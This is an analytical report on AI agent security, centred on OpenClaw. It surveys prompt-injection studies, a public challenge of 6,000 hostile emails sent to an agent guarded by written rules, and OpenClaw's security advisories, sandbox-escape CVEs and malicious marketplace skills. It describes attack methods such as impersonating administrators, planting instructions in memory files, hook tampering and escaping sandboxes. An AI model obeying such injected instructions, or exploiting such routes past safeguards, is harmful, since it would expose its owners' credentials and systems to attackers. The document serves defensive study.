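The choice of model matters most when an attack depends on the model making a bad decision. *Trojan Horse* (2026) tested coding agents on software projects containing hostile instructions and code. Swapping the model changed the attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while swapping the framework changed it by at most 9.1. The paper advises developers to choose a safe model before choosing an agent for its tools.

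That advice helps much less when the framework runs the attacker's code by itself. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) studied hooks, which are commands that a framework runs automatically when a particular event occurs. An attacker who controls an update to a hook can change its command. In OpenClaw, Codex CLI and Claude Code, attack success rates barely varied between models (standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points). They varied more in four other frameworks, probably because the model had more influence over whether the event occurred.

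A framework can also make a model more likely to notice an attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the same Claude Opus model on the same hostile project in two coding agents. The model detected the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code, which pauses before running commands, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, which runs them and then reports. Copilot CLI did better on a second version of the attack because its built-in instructions led the model to flag an unfamiliar web address, so neither framework was safer in general.

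### Whether the weakness is "structural"

Wang, Tu and colleagues called the weakness they found in a live OpenClaw instance "structural, not model-specific", although their results differed widely between models. OpenClaw's editable persistent files expose it to attack with any model, but the model affects how often attacks succeed because it may refuse to save the attacker's text or to act on it. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have made the agent much safer without removing the underlying weakness.

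Their experiment is weaker evidence that the design causes the problem, because they never changed the framework. The AutoRedClaw results add evidence from SeClaw, which also has persistent files, but where planting succeeded in only 6% to 20% of cases. Editable files can therefore be harder to poison than OpenClaw's, although SeClaw's protection would leave some of its users' work unfinished.

The effect of the model depends on the framework, and vice versa, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the risk. Replacing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the planting rate by 52 percentage points in ZeroClaw, 17 in OpenClaw and 11 in SeClaw. How much the framework seems to matter also depends on which frameworks are compared. If Li and colleagues had tested only OpenClaw and Nanobot, whose average planting rates were 65.7% and 64.2%, the framework would have seemed almost irrelevant.

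*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on Gray Swan's public competition, found that a model's resistance to attack depended more on its family and training than on its general ability.

### Why rates from different tests cannot form one ranking

Li and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 on older sets of attacks. Attacks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn succeeded no more than 1% of the time. On DTap's set, the rates were 40.0% for GPT-5.4 and 25.2% for Sonnet. On the new planting cases, they were 64.7% and 62.0%. Because the same model's rate varies this much between attack sets, someone who compared Sonnet's 1% from one paper with another model's 20% from a second paper could easily choose the worse model.

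The tests also count different events, so MaxClaw's lower rate does not mean it is safer than ZeroClaw. MaxClaw carried out 33 of 205 risky requests (16.1%), while ZeroClaw's average planting rate of 26.3% is the share of attacks that changed its files or skills.

Even the ranking of models by vulnerability may not carry over to another framework. *INFUSE* (2026) took attacks that had worked in one simple coding agent and replayed them against the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI. The models most vulnerable in the simple agent were not consistently the most vulnerable to the replayed attacks. In AutoRedClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest planting rate of the four models in OpenClaw but the second highest in Nanobot.

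Using one set of attacks for every model removes some of these problems, but the attacker may still be more effective against one model than another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes injection tests by Gray Swan, some of them in OpenClaw, and warns readers to compare models cautiously because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude models. This training may make the attacker better at finding weaknesses in Claude models than in models it was not trained against.

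## An open challenge: 6,000 hostile emails to one agent

In February 2026, a public challenge invited anyone with an email account to attack an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Fernando Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that more than 2,000 people sent the agent over 6,000 emails, and nobody obtained the secret they were after. In laboratory tests of OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 had carried out harmful actions in 33% to 55% of trials with planted changes. Both results can be right because the attackers had very different advantages in the two settings.

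### How the challenge worked

Irarrázaval set up the agent, called Fiu, on a rented server with its own Gmail account and a file of secrets. To win, a sender had to make Fiu reveal what was in the file. Sponsors raised the prize to $1,000, according to the challenge's web page, hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026). People could try more than once, but only by email, and the rules banned flooding the mailbox and attacking the server directly.

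Fiu's only added protection was a short set of written rules. In the June account, Irarrázaval lists four things Fiu must never do in response to an email: reveal the secrets file or other credentials, change its own files, run commands or code, or send data to outside systems. Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), written in February, gives a longer version of about 15 lines, including a separate block on the secrets file that barred Fiu from even paraphrasing its contents.

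Irarrázaval also told Fiu not to answer emails without approval, because thousands of replies would have cost too much. This was another written rule, and Fiu could still send email. An attacker therefore had to get the agent to break both this rule and the one about the secret. People whose attempts failed normally heard nothing back. A public log showed who had written and when, but not the text of the emails, so outsiders cannot judge how good the attacks were.

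### What happened to the agent

Irarrázaval posted the address on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Three days later, 1,600 senders had written 4,000 emails. Some posed as OpenClaw administrators or auditors, or claimed to be handling an emergency. Several wrote in French, Spanish or Italian, and one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval thought that fake support tickets and other requests that looked legitimate came closer to working than blunt orders to ignore the rules, but neither worked.

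The volume of mail and the agent's rapid requests to Gmail triggered Google's fraud detection. Google suspended the account, and Irarrázaval needed three days to get it back. Using the model cost more than $500, or about 8 cents per email.

After a few hundred attacks, Fiu started skipping emails that looked like further injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. At around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". Some people wrote to congratulate Fiu on the challenge reaching the top of Hacker News, and it replied to one of them that the congratulations might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information.

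At first, Fiu read its emails in batches. When a batch began with obvious attacks, Fiu was more likely to treat the later emails as attacks too, so a subtle attack could fail because of the emails before it. Irarrázaval then changed the setup so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context. Other emails in a batch could no longer influence Fiu, but the note in memory may still have done so, because OpenClaw loads its long-term memory file into new sessions. Irarrázaval doesn't say how many emails Fiu had read before the change.

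### What zero successes can establish

Zero successes do not mean that the success rate was zero. Suppose that every email had the same chance *p* of succeeding and that no email affected another. The chance that all 6,000 failed would be (1 − *p*)^6000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^6000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6000) ≈ 0.0005

The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. If the true rate were higher, a trial of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

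But the emails were not independent. If Fiu resisted one of the 20 variations that a person sent in four minutes, it would probably have resisted most of the others. Counting each of the 2,000 senders as a single attempt gives an upper bound of 0.15% per sender. This still assumes that the senders' results were independent, but because of the batches and the note in memory, one person's email could reduce the next person's chances.

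The emails also varied. Some were congratulations, and the emails Fiu skipped hardly count as attempts. Many senders were probably curious readers trying the first trick they thought of. If only 300 of the emails came from skilled attackers, the upper bound on the success rate of a skilled attempt would be about 1%, 20 times the bound for all 6,000 emails.

Even a perfectly measured bound would cover only one goal, one model and one setup. Irarrázaval did not run Fiu without the rules or with a weaker model, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the rules and the model. The model's reasoning referred to the rules, which suggests that they helped. Irarrázaval also gives the model much of the credit and expects smaller ones to do worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

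The choice of goal matters most for backdoors, because an attacker who wants lasting control needs the agent to change a setting or a persistent file and doesn't need a reply. Fiu's rules prohibited it from changing its own files, but the prize was for extracting the secret, and Irarrázaval does not report whether any email led to such a change. In August 2026, IronCore Labs reported that traces of injections an OpenClaw agent had refused could still remain in its memory files.

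In a short comment on the trial, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) was surprised that nobody had extracted the secret. Irarrázaval had also expected prompt injection to be much easier and came away less worried, but still would not give an agent arbitrary permissions. That position seems about right, because the trial is good evidence that a stranger who sends a single email is unlikely to get a well-guarded secret out of a strong model. It is much weaker evidence about a patient attacker, or about an agent whose owner wants it to act on its mail.

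### Why laboratory rates are so much higher

Differences between models cannot explain the whole gap between the laboratory and challenge results, because the laboratory tests included Opus 4.6, the model used in the challenge. They do help explain the highest laboratory rates, which were above 80% and came from less resistant models.

Access to the agent probably explains much of the difference. The laboratory tests made it easy to plant an attack and mainly measured what the agent did afterwards. Fiu's attackers had no such access, so each email had to succeed on its own.

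The goals differed too. Fiu's rules named the secrets file, so the model didn't need to work out who was asking before refusing to reveal it. In the laboratory, the harmful action was often something an assistant might properly do, such as issuing a refund, so an owner who sometimes wanted refunds issued couldn't simply forbid them.

Fiu also had far more warning than an ordinary assistant. Its rules described the attacks in advance, and nearly everything in its inbox was hostile. In a normal inbox, one hostile email might arrive among hundreds the owner wants handled. An agent as suspicious as Fiu, which treated even congratulations as a possible trick, would be safer there but not very useful.

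Finally, the attackers learned very little from their failures. Irarrázaval says Fiu would have answered every email if credits had been unlimited, because an attacker who exchanges 20 messages with an agent is more dangerous than one who sends 20 separate emails. The attack Lakera published in February supports this, since it worked only after repeated conversations had changed the agent's memory.

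In other tests, Opus 4.6's resistance depended strongly on the setting. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a leaderboard for an indirect injection benchmark, gives an overall attack success rate of 10.7% against Opus 4.6, compared with 16.6% to 29.6% for four other models. But Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* (2026) shows that every attack succeeded against all five models in the benchmark's 15 group-chat cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as 82%, by the same reasoning as for Fiu's emails.

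### A competition with better-informed attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a much larger public test, Gray Swan's three-week competition. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and the British government's AI Security Institute helped design it, and the prizes totalled $40,000. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that controlled a computer through its screen.

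In each scenario, a user asked the agent for something harmless, and the participant controlled one piece of the content the agent would read. In one, the user asked for urgent emails, and the participant used a hostile marketing email to try to make the agent mark a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer.

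Participants had advantages that Fiu's attackers lacked. They could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They could also try repeatedly and read the agent's response before submitting an attempt for judging. They submitted only 67,634 of their roughly 272,000 attempts. The published success rates, such as 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, divide successes by all attempts, including early drafts. The rate across all models is 3.2% by this method and would be 12.8% if only submissions were counted.

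Few attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants made about 12,000 of them and succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They succeeded in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, 6,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes. Fiu's attackers had none, a difference far too large to be luck. Opus 4.6 is newer and may be more resistant, but the difference in conditions probably matters more, because attackers in the competition could see what they were doing wrong.

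The researchers also tested whether attacks carry over from one model to another. They replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 against the other models, where 44% to 81% succeeded, so an attacker who gets past a strong model can often reuse the attack on weaker ones. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

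Gray Swan's researchers regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely know so much about a conversation. The rates don't cover attacks that build up over several turns. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, to make the comparison fair to models without it.

### Figures that developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish injection results for many of their new models. The table shows how the rates depend on the test and the number of attempts. "Safeguards" are extra protections the developer places around the model.

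| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-controlling agent, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-controlling agent, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-controlling agent, safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
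| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Rate per attempt | 2.94% |

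The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's report on the model, are the most useful for interpreting the email challenge because Fiu ran on that model. It resisted every attack in the coding tests, but when it controlled a screen, attacks succeeded in most scenarios once the attacker had 200 attempts. The coding result alone would badly understate the risk of giving the model control of a screen.

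Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 in coding tests, according to figures from VentureBeat. The newer model isn't necessarily less resistant to attacks, because the attacker in its test was an automated tool that adapts its attacks, and Anthropic may have made the test harder between the two releases.

The trend is clearer on the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on that benchmark. The 0.1% rate for Fable 5.1 is based on a single attempt, so it is not directly comparable with the other rates.

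OpenAI's tests show that a model's resistance to direct attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to hostile emails, which are indirect attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Its failure rate for indirect attacks was about 75 times higher. Both rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they do not estimate how often real users suffer an attack.

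These models are no longer the newest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic announced its latest model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model's results were similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

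Anthropic's best published result is for Opus 5 in a web browser, where attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios are a fair sample of what a browser agent encounters, the calculation used for Fiu's emails puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at 2.3%.

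## What 470 security advisories show about the code

Even if a model never followed a hostile instruction, the software around it could still have ordinary security flaws. Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, soon after OpenClaw became famous, researchers filed 470 security advisories against it, about six a day. An advisory is a published notice of a flaw that usually lists the affected and corrected versions. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted all 470 to find out which parts of the framework had failed and why.

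### Where the flaws were

The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of the month, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first group. The remaining 247 came between the start of March and mid-April.

The number of advisories depends on how closely people examined the code as well as on its quality. OpenClaw's sudden popularity drew researchers, many of whom searched the code with AI tools. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* requires detailed evidence with each report because of "the volume of AI-generated scanner findings". A less popular project may have few advisories because fewer people looked for flaws.

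Suwansathit and colleagues classified flaws by the component that contained them and by the stage of an attack where they would be useful. They took five stages, such as stealing credentials and gaining higher privileges, from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. They added a sixth, context manipulation, because an attacker who influences what the model reads may not need to break any code. They reported the number of flaws for each component but not for each stage.

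| Component | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and routes requests | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Receive messages and check who sent them | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | Handle files, run commands and control a browser | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | Isolates the agent's commands | 39 | 8.3% |
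| Skills and plug-ins | Add third-party instructions and code | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text the model receives | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | Runs everything on the owner's machine | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model | Exchanges text with the model's provider | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | Pass requests from one agent to another | 1 | 0.2% |

The gateway and the message channels together account for 240 advisories, just over half. The gateway also has the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

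The ranking changed as researchers kept looking. In February, when there were 190 advisories, the command policy came first with 46, ahead of the gateway with 40. The paper does not explain how the team classified flaws that involved several components, or whether two people working separately would have agreed. The largest differences in the table are probably too big for this to matter. The paper's account of causes is less well supported, because much of it relies on the February advisories. For example, it discusses only 35 of the 119 flaws in the message channels. All of the advisories predate version 2.0.

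### Many separate checks instead of one policy

The paper's main finding is that OpenClaw's developers programmed trust decisions separately in many places, with no single policy for all of them. The message channels are the clearest example, because each of the 15 adapters had its own check on who could give the agent orders. A safe check uses the permanent account number that the service assigns to each person. Several adapters also accepted names, which people can change, and this mistake led to 13 advisories.

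The developers knew about the behaviour. They regarded accepting usernames in the Telegram adapter as a convenience, and one of the project's automated tests confirmed that the adapter did so. When they fixed the flaw, they kept the test but reversed its pass condition. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws.

The message channels may have a high count in the table partly because there are so many of them. If 15 adapters repeat the same check, one misunderstanding can produce many advisories, whereas the same misunderstanding in a shared function might produce only one.

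Separate checks can also fail in combination. The researchers describe three flaws, rated moderate or high, in parts of OpenClaw that each relied on an assumption about the others. Together, the flaws let an attacker start from one of the agent's tool calls and end up running commands on the host computer. No part of the software examined the whole sequence, so none could detect the problem. An owner who installed updates only for critical flaws could have remained exposed to this attack.

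Suwansathit and colleagues propose that every request carry a record of its source, and that one policy decide whether that source may ask for that action. OpenClaw's developers had already done something similar in one place, where one agent sends an instruction to another agent's session. The second agent used to receive the instruction as if the owner had typed it. After the fix, OpenClaw labels the message as coming from another session and keeps it out of the memory it builds from the owner's conversations.

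Labels like these are useful, but they don't solve the confused deputy problem, because software still cannot determine which text in the model's context caused its next tool call.

The finding explains some groups of flaws better than others. The researchers trace three flaws in the command policy to a different mistake. OpenClaw judged a command by its text, although the command's effect depends on how the computer interprets that text. A single central policy that judged commands the same way would have had the same flaws. The paper also doesn't compare OpenClaw with a framework that has one central policy, so it cannot show how many of the 470 flaws such a policy would have prevented.

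### Why injection hardly appears

Only 11 advisories concern the context window, even though the best-known attacks on OpenClaw began with indirect injection. The paper describes four of these advisories that involve indirect injection. In each, OpenClaw put outside text into the context window without accounting for instructions it might contain. In one, OpenClaw placed information about a Slack channel in the system prompt, among the agent's own rules. Developers can correct a mistake like this by moving or labelling the text.

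They cannot correct a model's decision to follow a hostile instruction in the same way. OpenClaw lists reports of prompt injection under "Not vulnerabilities by design" unless they show a way past a policy, a login or a sandbox. The rule was broader at release 2026.2.22, in the middle of the second wave of advisories, when OpenClaw excluded "Prompt injection attacks" without exception.

The maintainers' main reason is that they never relied on the model to keep the owner safe. Their policy describes the model as "not a trusted principal", so a report that somebody has manipulated it only confirms their assumption.

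The project also has a practical reason, since it has no budget to pay for reports and already receives many poor ones. An attacker can rephrase an injection endlessly, so people could submit thousands of reports about the same weakness. If one of the 6,000 emails to Irarrázaval's agent had worked, the maintainers could have done little about it except recommend a stronger model.

How strict this rule is depends on which limits are switched on. The sandbox and approval prompts are off by default for a single trusted owner, so an injected instruction to run a command bypasses no limit and does not count as a vulnerability. If the owner had switched on the sandbox and the same instruction had escaped from it, the maintainers would treat the escape as a flaw. The permissive settings therefore reduce the number of recognised vulnerabilities while leaving the owner more exposed.

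Memory files are another weak point in the maintainers' case. The security policy excludes attacks that require the ability to edit them, on the ground that anyone who can do so has "already crossed the trusted operator boundary". That is true of a person who has broken into the computer, but the agent also edits these files as part of its normal work, and the experiments on planted instructions showed that a stranger's document can influence what it writes. The policy then excludes both the injection, because it is only an injection, and the changed file, because only a trusted person should have been able to change it.

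In HiddenLayer's attack, a web page led to an unsandboxed command that changed a persistent file. Under these exclusions, the project would probably not have counted any of this as a vulnerability. Yet MITRE concluded from the attack that one injection could turn a model into a "persistent, automated command & control implant", meaning that an attacker could keep sending it orders.

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates the risk from direct injection as critical and from indirect injection as high, and gives them the top two priority levels. It refers readers to the security policy for what counts as a reportable flaw. The policy's rule makes sense for a model's mistakes, which no patch can correct, but it makes less sense for persistent files, because ordinary code could restrict what an agent writes to them after reading untrusted text.

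The rule also changes what researchers submit. A March 2026 report in GitLab's advisory database includes a section arguing that its flaw is in scope under OpenClaw's policy. The flaw was a missing permission check, but someone who has found an injection attack has the same incentive to look for a broken limit and build the report around it. The advisory would then probably count towards the gateway, the tools or the sandbox, even though the attack began with injected text.

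The figure of 11 is therefore a count of accepted flaws in how OpenClaw handles the context window. It does not measure how many attacks start with injection or how often such attacks succeed. Researchers send their reports privately, so outsiders cannot tell how many the maintainers have closed under the rule.

### The settings guard

The outdated list of forbidden settings described earlier is one flaw that did qualify under the rule. It let a steered model make lasting unsafe changes through OpenClaw's gateway tool.

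OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains why the maintainers accepted this flaw as a vulnerability. The guard that used the list was an explicit limit on what the model could change on the owner's behalf, so bypassing it broke one of the project's own rules. Without the guard, the same attack might have counted only as injection. The official severity score is 7.7 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026). The advisory came out in May, so it is not among the 470.

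Only the owner's agent could use the gateway tool. This restriction offers little protection against indirect injection, which reaches the agent while it is working for its owner.

The developers first tried to repair the list of forbidden settings. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) describes how version 2026.4.20 added several kinds of settings that the guard had missed, including those for the sandbox, plug-ins and logins. Other sensitive settings were still unprotected. In version 2026.4.23 the developers replaced the list with a short one of settings that an agent may change. These cover some details of its prompts and model, and whether it responds only when somebody mentions it. The guard rejects changes to any other setting.

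A list of permitted settings is safer than a list of forbidden ones when a developer forgets to update it. Suppose a developer adds a setting that decides which outside service receives the owner's login details, but does not update the list. If the list names forbidden settings, the agent can change the new setting, and nobody may notice until an attacker does. If it names permitted settings, the agent cannot change the new one. Owners who need the agent to do so will probably complain, and a developer can then consider whether it is safe.

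Security specialists call the second behaviour "failing closed". It matters especially in software that changes as quickly as OpenClaw, because developers can forget to update the list each time they add a setting. A list of permitted settings can still fail if a developer adds a dangerous setting to it or misjudges what a permitted one can do. But a short list of permitted settings is much easier to review than everything missing from a long list of blocked ones.

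The new guard addresses part of the attack Zenity demonstrated in February, in which a document led OpenClaw to add a chat channel for the attacker. An agent that tried to add a channel through the guarded tool would now fail, but it is unclear whether Zenity's agent used that tool. OpenClaw also keeps its settings in files on the owner's computer, and an agent with broad access to files or commands may be able to reach them without the tool. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises owners not to give the agent's file tools access to the folder that holds these settings.

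The same page describes a later design, in which the gateway tool can no longer change settings. To make a lasting change, an agent must send a request to a separate part of OpenClaw, which turns it into one of a fixed set of operations. A person must approve the change under restricted permissions, but under the default, Full Access, OpenClaw makes any permitted change without asking. The fixed set prevents arbitrary edits, but it doesn't show whether the owner or a hostile document prompted the request. For owners who keep the default, the later design may be less strict than the April list, depending on which operations it permits.

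Neither design addresses the later stages of Zenity's attack, namely the altered identity file and the scheduled task in Windows. OpenClaw's own scheduling tool also creates jobs that continue after a conversation ends. The maintainers advise owners to remove the gateway and scheduling tools from any agent that handles untrusted content. Their threat model still lists a check for settings tampering as a medium-priority item to build.

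### CVE-2026-25253, the one-click flaw

OpenClaw's best-known flaw, which did not involve the model, was that it could take a gateway's address from a web link, connect to it without asking and send it a login token (NVD, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail*, 2026). NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, classifies this as an incorrect transfer of a resource (the token) to a place that should not have had it.

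An owner only had to click a hostile link or visit a hostile website. With the stolen token, an attacker could log in to the owner's gateway, change the rules for the sandbox and tools, and run commands on the computer, according to GitLab. Owners whose OpenClaw accepted connections only from their own machine were vulnerable too, because their browser made the outgoing connection.

The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, three days before the security company Depthfirst disclosed it on 1 February. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reports that researchers soon found the fix incomplete, because an attacker could still bypass the sandbox. Version 2026.1.30 corrected that. On 3 February the American cybersecurity agency CISA judged that the flaw gave an attacker total control but was hard to exploit automatically, and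 it knew only of a proof of concept, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026).

Suwansathit and colleagues appear to cite the same advisory in their three-flaw chain, but they give a tool call from the agent as the starting point, whereas the official records give a link. The developers may have fixed both routes at about the same time. Anyone relying on the paper's account should check it against the original advisories.

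### Claw Chain

In May 2026 the data-security company Cyera published four more flaws under the name Claw Chain. *Claw Chain* (2026) gives each flaw's severity on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Severity | What went wrong | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | 9.6, critical | A file's location could change between OpenClaw's check and its writing of the file | Write outside the sandbox and leave a backdoor |
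| CVE-2026-44115 | 8.8, high | The check on a command missed part of what the command would do | Obtain keys and passwords available to the agent |
| CVE-2026-44118 | 7.8, high | OpenClaw accepted an unverified label as proof that a request came from the owner | Take over the owner's control of settings and scheduled jobs |
| CVE-2026-44113 | 7.7, high | A file's location could change between OpenClaw's check and its reading of the file | Read private files outside the sandbox |

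An attacker first needs a foothold inside the sandbox, which Cyera says could come from a malicious plug-in, an injection or some other hostile input. The attacker could then steal credentials, gain the owner's privileges and plant a lasting backdoor on the host. Cyera does not describe an actual attack. The developers fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*.

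The most severe of the four vulnerabilities, with a score of 9.6, allowed writes outside OpenShell, one of the sandboxes that OpenClaw can use. Cyera warns about the many OpenClaw servers reachable from the internet, but that number doesn't show how many of them used OpenShell. Owners without a sandbox were not exposed to the escape, but they were no safer, because the documented default without a sandbox already let an injected command write to the files that the sandbox was meant to protect.

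### How flaws and injection make each other worse

A flaw like the one-click bug works the same way whichever model the owner has chosen, and it stops working when the owner installs the right update. How injection works depends on the model, and installing an update does not stop it. An owner can therefore learn a good deal about known flaws by checking the version number, but much less about injection.

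Prompt injection makes many flaws easier to exploit remotely. The attacks on the settings guard required control of a model with the owner's tools, and the Claw Chain attack requires a foothold inside the sandbox. In conventional software, such requirements stop most outsiders, so flaws that need existing access usually get lower severity scores. With an agent, a stranger might gain that access through an email or web page. An owner who postpones an update because the flaw looks hard to reach may be underestimating the risk.

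Flaws increase the damage that a successful injection can do. On a sandboxed agent, the chance that an injection leads to a host-level backdoor is roughly the chance that the model follows the hostile instruction multiplied by the chance that the attacker then escapes the sandbox. Suppose the model follows one hostile instruction in 200, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition. If the attacker then escapes one time in 100, one attempt in 20,000 produces a backdoor. With no change in the model's resistance, a flaw that makes escape almost certain raises that rate to nearly one in 200.

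Some flaws also make the injection itself more likely to succeed. OpenClaw placed information about a Slack channel among the agent's rules, where a hostile sentence would have looked more like an instruction from the owner than the same sentence in an email. Fixing the flaw removed this misleading sign that the text was trustworthy, but did not make the model better at recognising attacks.

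## Studies of add-on marketplaces and of poisoned models

An attacker can target an OpenClaw agent by persuading its owner to install a hostile skill, without needing a flaw in OpenClaw's code or a cleverly written email. Almost anyone can publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and in early 2026 security companies found hundreds of malicious ones there. Owners also choose the model their agent runs on, and someone may have tampered with it, although the evidence for this danger comes from experiments, not known attacks.

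### Why a skill is an unusual package

Criminals have long hidden malware in the packages that programmers get from strangers and use to build software. An ordinary package is code that other programs call, while a skill is mainly a page of written instructions, and some skills contain no code.

The agent reads an installed skill's instructions as trusted guidance on how to do its job. If an email described a certain folder as safe to delete, the agent would have some reason to be suspicious because the email came from outside, but it will probably take the same sentence in an installed skill as expert advice. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that a skill with identical text can also have different powers on different installations, because each owner allows the agent different tools.

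Code in a skill is a separate danger because the agent can run it without the model reading it first. This often happened in the tests on a live OpenClaw agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that nothing isolates a skill from the agent that runs it. Installing a skill therefore gives its author the agent's access to files, commands and logged-in accounts.

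In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, argues that programmers can't check skills by reading them first, as they can with ordinary code, because a file can look innocent and the result depends on how the model interprets it. This is true of subtle attacks, but reading would still have exposed many of the malicious skills that appeared in February, which told users to install an unknown program.

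### A poisoned skill made to look popular

O'Reilly tested the registry in a demonstration that MITRE dates to 26 January. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that he published a skill that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. When somebody used it, the skill displayed a harmless message that they had been hacked. A criminal could have used the same access to steal passwords or install a host-level backdoor.

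ClawHub displayed each skill's download count. O'Reilly found a flaw that let one person inflate that number, and used it to raise the skill's count to more than 4,000. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before O'Reilly ended the experiment, The Stack reports.

Almost all of the "4,000+ downloads within a single hour" that MITRE reports for the skill were fake, so the figure does not mean that thousands of people fell for it. The demonstration did show that a stranger's skill could run commands on other people's computers, and that a high download count was no sign of safety.

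### 341 or 1,184 malicious skills

Criminals began publishing malicious skills at about the same time. The first one listed in a timeline by the Chinese security company Antiy appeared on 27 January, and seven accounts published 386 malicious skills on 31 January alone.

The security company Koi published the first large count of malicious skills, *ClawHavoc*, on 1 February 2026. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw agent, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (11.9%). Koi attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

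Most ClawHavoc skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or YouTube summarisers. Their instructions told users to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent with permission to run commands might have followed the instructions by itself, but the skills could also work by deceiving the agent's owner. ClawHavoc is therefore better evidence of poor marketplace security than of how vulnerable models are to injection.

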